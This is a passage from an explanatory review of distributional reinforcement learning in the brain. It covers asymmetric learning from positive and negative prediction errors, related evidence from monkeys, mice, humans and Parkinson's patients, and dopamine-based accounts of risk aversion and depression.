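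Suppose a cue that has never been rewarded is now followed by a reward of 1 on every trial. A neuron with α⁺ = 0.6 has prediction errors of 1, 0.4 and 0.16 on the first three trials. With α⁺ = 0.2, the errors are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Scaling multiplies all of a neuron's responses by the same number, which doesn't change how fast they shrink from trial to trial, so we can infer the learning rate from how fast they shrink.

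Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for both asymmetries in earlier recordings from macaque monkeys. In one task, two monkeys chose between pictures with known chances of a reward. They picked the better picture 98% of the time, so they had little left to learn. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, 41 of 213 neurons signalled prediction errors, and some of these appeared optimistic and others pessimistic. The neurons' reversal points correlated between separate halves of the trials (R = 0.44, P = 0.003), and the differences carried over to a second set of pictures. Asymmetric scaling at the time of the outcome was also consistent, and neurons with more optimistic scaling had higher reversal points (R = 0.41, P = 0.0079).

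These reversal points reflect a neuron's prediction less directly than those of dopamine neurons. Many cortical neurons fire above baseline for every picture, so Muller and colleagues measured where a neuron's response crossed its own average. A curved response can shift this point without any difference in prediction. For example, suppose the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common and a neuron responds to them with 0, 1, 2 and 7 spikes. Its average response is 2.5 spikes, which it crosses at a value of 3.1. The neuron looks optimistic because a straight-line response would cross its average at a value of 2.5. Muller and colleagues note that normalised reward coding, as in Louie's model, could produce such curves.

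The second task provides better evidence because it measures learning. Two other monkeys had to keep learning the values of four cues, whose values each changed every five to nine trials. Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 neurons that signalled prediction errors: one with neither asymmetry, one with each asymmetry alone, and one with both. The model with both asymmetries predicted held-out trials best, and the model with neither did worst.

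In 33 neurons that met a stricter definition of error coding, the asymmetries in learning and scaling were both stable across halves of the data (R = 0.62 and 0.58, respectively). Their correlation with each other was 0.37 (P = 0.03), or about 0.6 after correcting for noise in both measures. Neurons whose firing favoured positive errors thus tended to learn faster from those errors, as the expectile theory predicts. Curved reward coding alone doesn't explain the difference in learning rates.

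All of this evidence is correlational and comes from two monkeys per task. Muller and colleagues found little sign of the same pattern in other prefrontal regions, possibly because fewer neurons there signal prediction errors. Within the anterior cingulate, neurons nearer the front were more optimistic (R = 0.37, P = 0.016). If other regions have a similar gradient, connections between matching positions could link optimistic errors to optimistic predictions. The cortex's gradient might come from dopamine neurons, or the cortex might develop its own distributional code.

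## Asymmetric learning and risk-taking in humans and animals

If a person values gambles with a single channel, learning more from bad surprises than from good ones should make them avoid risk, and the opposite bias should make them seek it. Researchers can test this without recording from neurons by estimating a person's learning rates and attitude to risk from their choices.

### Estimating two learning rates from choices

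Nobody can observe a learning rate directly, so researchers fit a model with two parts. The two-rate rule updates the value of each option after each outcome, and a choice rule turns the values into probabilities. The usual choice rule is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(V_A − V_B)))

where b measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. At b = 0 they choose at random.

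Suppose someone values both a sure slot machine and a risky one at 20 cents, and the risky one then pays nothing. With α⁻ = 0.4, its value falls to 12 cents, and with b = 0.2 the probability that the person picks the sure machine next time is 83%. With α⁻ = 0.1, the value falls only to 18 cents and the probability is 60%. Picking the sure machine would therefore slightly favour the higher learning rate. The researchers multiply the probabilities of all the choices the person made and search for the values of α⁺, α⁻ and b that maximize the product.

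### Sure and risky slot machines

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, used this method with 16 people in a brain scanner. Participants had to learn the payoffs of five slot machines from experience. One machine always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20, two paid nothing, and one paid 40 or nothing with equal chance. In 30 of the 234 trials, participants chose between the sure 20 and the risky machine, which have the same mean payoff. On many other trials only one machine was available, so people kept learning about the risky machine even if they preferred to avoid it.

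A channel should value the risky machine at 40τ cents, so anyone with τ below 0.5 should prefer the sure 20 cents. Most participants preferred the sure 20 cents, and a few preferred the risky machine. Across participants, the share of sure choices correlated at 0.90 with (α⁻ − α⁺)/(α⁻ + α⁺), which equals 1 − 2τ. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers estimated the learning rates from the same choices.

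The comparison between models is better evidence. Adding a second learning rate significantly improved the fit for 14 of the 16 people, while adding a curved utility function did so for only 6. The two-rate model also fitted better than the curved-utility model for 15 of the 16.

The scans provided a separate measure of value. Activity in the nucleus accumbens followed the pattern of a prediction error, so its response when a machine appeared reflected how much the person expected from it. Niv and colleagues estimated these values from the trials with a single machine. People whose brain signal was higher for the sure 20 cents than for the risky machine chose the sure machine more often (r = 0.60). With 16 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.84. The signals for the sure payoffs of 0, 20 and 40 cents showed no curvature that matched people's risk attitudes,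 although the researchers note that a null result is inconclusive.

When the payouts arrived, the scans showed no difference between positive and negative errors that matched people's attitudes to risk. Niv and colleagues suggest that the unequal weighting could instead arise at the synapses that dopamine modifies. The signals of optimistic and pessimistic neurons could also have cancelled out, because a scan averages over many cells.

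The experiment had only one risky machine, so it couldn't test whether the bias grows with the spread of payoffs, as it does for an expectile. The results support one biased value per machine, which doesn't require a population of channels. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (2026) calls asymmetric prediction errors a compelling account of how the brain learns about variance. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* (2026) supports the same account in its title but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

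### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and the usual medication restores some of the lost dopamine. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, predicted that unmedicated patients would learn poorly from good outcomes, and that medicated patients would learn poorly from bad ones because the drug masks dips in dopamine.

Patients learned to choose between symbols in three pairs. Symbol A was correct 80% of the time and its partner B 20%. The other pairs were 70–30 (C and D) and 60–40 (E and F). The researchers then showed new pairings without feedback, to see how often people chose A and how often they avoided B. After exclusions, the sample included nine patients on medication, nine off it and 11 healthy older people.

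Medicated patients were relatively better at choosing A, and unmedicated patients at avoiding B (p = 0.04 for the interaction). Neither difference was significant on its own (p = 0.14 for choosing A and p = 0.07 for avoiding B), and neither group of patients differed significantly from the healthy group. A second task, with 17 medicated and eight unmedicated patients, gave a similar interaction (p = 0.023). All the patients who returned for a second session were off medication during it, so practice could have contributed, although the healthy participants did not improve between sessions.

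These results suggest that dopamine affects the balance between learning from good and bad outcomes, but they don't fit a single two-rate value well. Once such values have settled, they are:

| Symbol | Chance of being correct | Value at τ = 0.2 | Value at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Average of C, D, E and F | 50% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| B | 20% | 0.06 | 0.50 |

For the pessimist, A stands out from the other symbols by 0.28 and B by 0.16. If choices depend on these gaps, a pessimist should be better at choosing A than at avoiding B, and an optimist the reverse. If low dopamine makes people pessimistic, the patients' results show the opposite pattern. Frank and colleagues explain their results with separate "Go" and "NoGo" pathways (the D1 and D2 neurons), which learn what to choose and what to avoid. The study also didn't measure attitude to risk.

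### Habits that look like optimism

People and animals tend to repeat their choices whatever the outcome. Suppose someone picks the same lever again after a loss. A model without a term for habit can fit this choice only if the loss hardly lowered the lever's value, so the person's estimated α⁻ is small. The person then looks optimistic even if their learning rates are equal.

In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) demonstrated the problem by simulating learners with equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices. Fitting the two-rate model to these learners' choices wrongly suggested that they learned more from good outcomes. A hybrid model with two learning rates and a habit term largely removed this error. It also recovered real asymmetries in simulations where one rate was 2.5 times the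 other.

Sugawara and Katahira then ran the task online with 143 people. They found a clear optimistic bias when they fitted the two-rate model (p = 6 × 10⁻⁶), but the bias disappeared with the hybrid model (p = 0.59). The habit term had to include several past choices, because some bias remained when it included only the latest one (p = 0.03). When people also saw what the other option would have paid, estimates from the two-rate model suggested that they learned more from outcomes that confirmed their choice, but estimates from the hybrid model did not. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two published data sets that had seemed to show asymmetric learning, and the asymmetry remained in one of them.

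Habit can influence mice's choices more than reward does. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ten mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction earned a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after long blocks of trials. After a swap, the mice took about 11 trials to choose the newly better direction half of the time, compared with about two for an ideal learner. The researchers compared 13 models of the mice's choices. The five best all included habit, and in the simplest of these, habit had more than three times the influence of reward.

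Habit also seems to be a separate process in the brain. When Lebedeva and colleagues used light to silence part of the secondary motor cortex as mice chose, the mice repeated their choices less, but reward also influenced them less. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex after the outcome on several consecutive trials slowed learning from reward.

This is a serious problem for studies that report optimistic learning, but less so for Niv and colleagues. Their models had no habit term, but a habit of repeating choices pushes the estimates towards optimism, and most of their participants avoided risk. A habit of switching, however, could make people look pessimistic. When Sugawara and Katahira fitted a habit-only model to simulated pessimists, it classified them as habitual switchers.

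### Learning rates that change with the task

Estimates of the ratio of learning rates differ between tasks, although a fixed trait should give similar ratios. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* (2024) estimated α⁺/α⁻ at about 1.6 (τ = 0.62) in 13 mice that had to press a lever repeatedly for each reward, and cited a ratio of about 10 (τ = 0.91) from earlier work with scarce rewards. Even the smaller estimate is doubtful, because the model fit the lever presses no better with unequal rates than with equal ones.

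Asymmetric learning could be useful to an animal. In simulations by Bergerot and colleagues, optimism improved choices when rewards were rare, and pessimism improved them when rewards were common. The title of *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) indicates that risk attitudes also vary with circumstances.

The asymmetry in people's learning can change within a single experiment. In *Asymmetric learning and adaptability to changes in relational structure during transitive inference* (2025), participants learned the order of a set of items from pairwise comparisons, and the order later changed. Many learned more about the winner of each comparison than about the loser. In the best model, the two learning rates could reset after the order changed.

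A distributional theory can accommodate this by reweighting the channels while keeping each channel's τ fixed. But if the weights can take any value, the theory can fit almost any pattern of choices, so it needs independent neural evidence about the weights.

Risk attitudes can also change faster than learned values do. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) found in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* that people took more risks when a positive prediction error came just before the choice, and fewer after a negative one. Neither changes in learning rates nor curved utility explained the effect.

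### Parameters that imitate each other

A strong bias in a person who chooses inconsistently can look like a weak bias in a person who chooses consistently. With τ = 0.4, the risky slot machine is worth 16 cents, 4 less than the sure 20. With τ = 0.3, it is worth 12 cents, 8 less than the sure 20. If b is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, both people choose the sure machine 69% of the time.

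Choices with a correct answer help separate the two cases. When choosing between a sure 40 and a sure 20, the more consistent person is correct 98% of the time and the other 88%. Niv and colleagues included such choices, along with mild assumptions about which parameter values are realistic. But each person made only 30 choices between the sure 20 and the risky machine, so individual estimates of τ are probably rough.

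Bad luck can also make a learner look pessimistic. If the risky machine happens to pay nothing several times, even an unbiased learner will start to avoid it and may never discover that its estimate is too low. This is known as the "hot stove effect" (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026, *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*). In the slot-machine study, the trials with only one machine reduced this effect, and the effect can't explain why some people preferred the risky machine.

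A better fit does not by itself identify the cause. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) found that separate learning rates for rewards and omissions improved two different models of human choice, one in which people compare the values of the available options and one in which they decide whether to stay with the current option or leave it. The extra parameter therefore helps under different assumptions about what people are learning.

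### Baseline dopamine and pessimism

Some studies find that people with depression learn less than others from good outcomes but about as much from bad ones. Two accounts attribute this difference to dopamine.

Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, focus on the baseline level of dopamine between bursts and dips. Half of the D2 receptors are occupied at a dopamine concentration of about 10 nanomolar (nM), compared with about 1,000 nM for D1 receptors. At the normal baseline of 50–100 nM, most D2 receptors are occupied and most D1 receptors are free. D1 neurons learn from rises in dopamine and D2 neurons from dips, so the balance of learning depends on how strongly each receptor type responds to a small change around the baseline.

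The simplest binding curve shows how this works. If the baseline is D and half of the receptors are occupied at concentration K, the occupied share is D/(D + K) and the slope of the curve is K/(D + K)². Taking the D1 slope as α⁺ and the D2 slope as α⁻ gives:

| Baseline dopamine | D1 receptors occupied | D2 receptors occupied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nM | 5% | 83% | 0.25 |
| 100 nM | 9% | 91% | 0.50 |
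| 200 nM | 17% | 95% | 0.75 |

As baseline dopamine rises, the D2 receptors fill up and respond less to dips, so learning becomes more optimistic. A low baseline makes learning pessimistic, even if the dopamine neurons signal prediction errors normally.

Romero Pinto and Uchida report that the model explains biased learning in both mice and people. They also cite findings that dopamine medication changes the balance between learning from good and bad outcomes, and that people's learning rates correlate with how much dopamine their striatum can make. One weak point is the assumption that D1 and D2 receptors differ in how strongly they bind dopamine, which some researchers dispute at the molecular level. But the model needs only an effective difference, which is supported by recordings of chemical signals inside the cells. In behaving animals, rises in dopamine activate D1 neurons and dips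 activate D2 neurons.

The theory would be wrong if raising or lowering the baseline without changing bursts and dips had no effect on the balance of learning, or shifted it in the direction opposite to the one it predicts.

### Depression as a loss of optimistic channels

Grace and colleagues found that chronic mild stress in rodents silences many dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, while the others fire much as before. Starting from this finding, Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* that stress mainly silences the optimistic neurons. If all dopamine neurons instead carried the same prediction error, silencing some should weaken both bursts and dips, and so impair learning from losses as well as gains.

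For a coin flip that pays $1 or nothing, five channels with τ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 predict 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cents, which average 50 cents. Without the two most optimistic channels, the average is 30 cents. Every channel predicts 50 cents for a sure 50 cents, so an agent that uses the average of the remaining channels prefers the sure amount to the coin flip. The simulations by Botvinick and colleagues also produced lower value estimates, weaker responses to rewards and faster learning from losses than from gains.

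Several findings support the idea that depression involves a loss of active dopamine neurons. Silencing these neurons in rodents can cause behaviour that resembles depression, and stimulating them can prevent it. About 35% of people with Parkinson's disease have depression, and older people with fewer remaining dopamine neurons tend to have worse depressive symptoms. These findings don't show that the lost neurons are the optimistic ones, and Botvinick and colleagues call that claim the most speculative part of their theory. Some other animal models of depression have given conflicting results, and not every study finds that depressed people avoid risk or learn less from rewards.

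The theory predicts that in stressed rodents, most of the dopamine neurons that remain active will respond more steeply to negative errors than to positive ones, and few will show the reverse. If stress silenced optimistic and pessimistic neurons equally, the theory would be wrong.

The same recordings could help distinguish the two accounts. If baseline dopamine were low, all the channels would learn lower predictions, so the neurons' reversal points for variable rewards would fall, though the slopes of their responses could stay the same. If the optimistic neurons were silent, the highest reversal points would be missing, but the remaining neurons could keep their usual ones.

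Another problem is explaining how pessimistic values would lower mood, since rewards exceed a pessimistic channel's predictions on average. At τ = 0.2, the channel predicts 20 cents for the coin flip, which pays 50 cents on average, so its mean prediction error is +30 cents. Romero Pinto and Uchida cite evidence that mood depends on recent prediction errors, in which case pessimism alone should improve it. Botvinick and colleagues instead rely on research in which people reported their mood repeatedly during a task, and their mood tended to be better when expected rewards were higher. If mood depended only on prediction errors, Botvinick and colleagues' explanation of low mood would fail, though their explanation of risk aversion could still be right.

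### Do animals choose by the distribution or by its mean?

The explanation of risk aversion in depression assumes that choices depend on the average of all channels. An agent that used only its τ = 0.5 channel would still be risk-neutral after losing its optimistic channels. A brain could in principle store a whole reward distribution and choose by its mean, as ER-DQN does.

*The Experience-Experience Gap* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2025) tested whether people's choices depend on more than the mean outcome. Participants experienced several sets of outcomes, estimated the value of each set and said which they preferred. Their preferences departed from their own estimates when the task made the distributions easy to learn, but not when it made them difficult to learn. In the researchers' model, people who know the possible outcomes apply a utility function to each one. This suggests that people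 use distributions in their choices, but not that they store them as expectiles, since someone who remembered individual outcomes could behave the same way.

The brain might also learn the mean and the risk separately. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of 41 people, which showed signals in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, for outcomes that were more or less surprising than expected. These signals differ from reward prediction errors. For example, the risky slot machine always pays 20 cents more or less than its mean, so someone familiar with it is wrong about the reward every time but right about the size of the surprise. An animal could avoid risk by subtracting a penalty for expected surprise from an unbiased estimate of the mean.

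Manipulating neurons does not easily show whether animals choose using a learned distribution of rewards or only its mean. Lowet and colleagues changed anticipatory licking in mice by switching D1 and D2 neurons on and off, but the mice were not choosing between rewards. Even if silencing D1 neurons made an animal avoid risky options, the animal might still be choosing by its estimate of the mean, which the silencing had distorted.

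A better test would be to change what the animal needs. Suppose it has learned that one lever always gives 5 drops of water and another gives either 10 or nothing, and it now needs at least 8. Only an animal that could use the distribution would have a reason to switch to the risky lever on its first choice after the change, before it has learned anything new.

Researchers could then repeat the test after damaging dopamine neurons. Lowet and colleagues found that such damage made fixed and variable rewards harder to tell apart from activity in the striatum. If the animals still preferred larger sure rewards but no longer switched levers when their needs changed, this would be evidence that the distribution learned through dopamine guides their choices.
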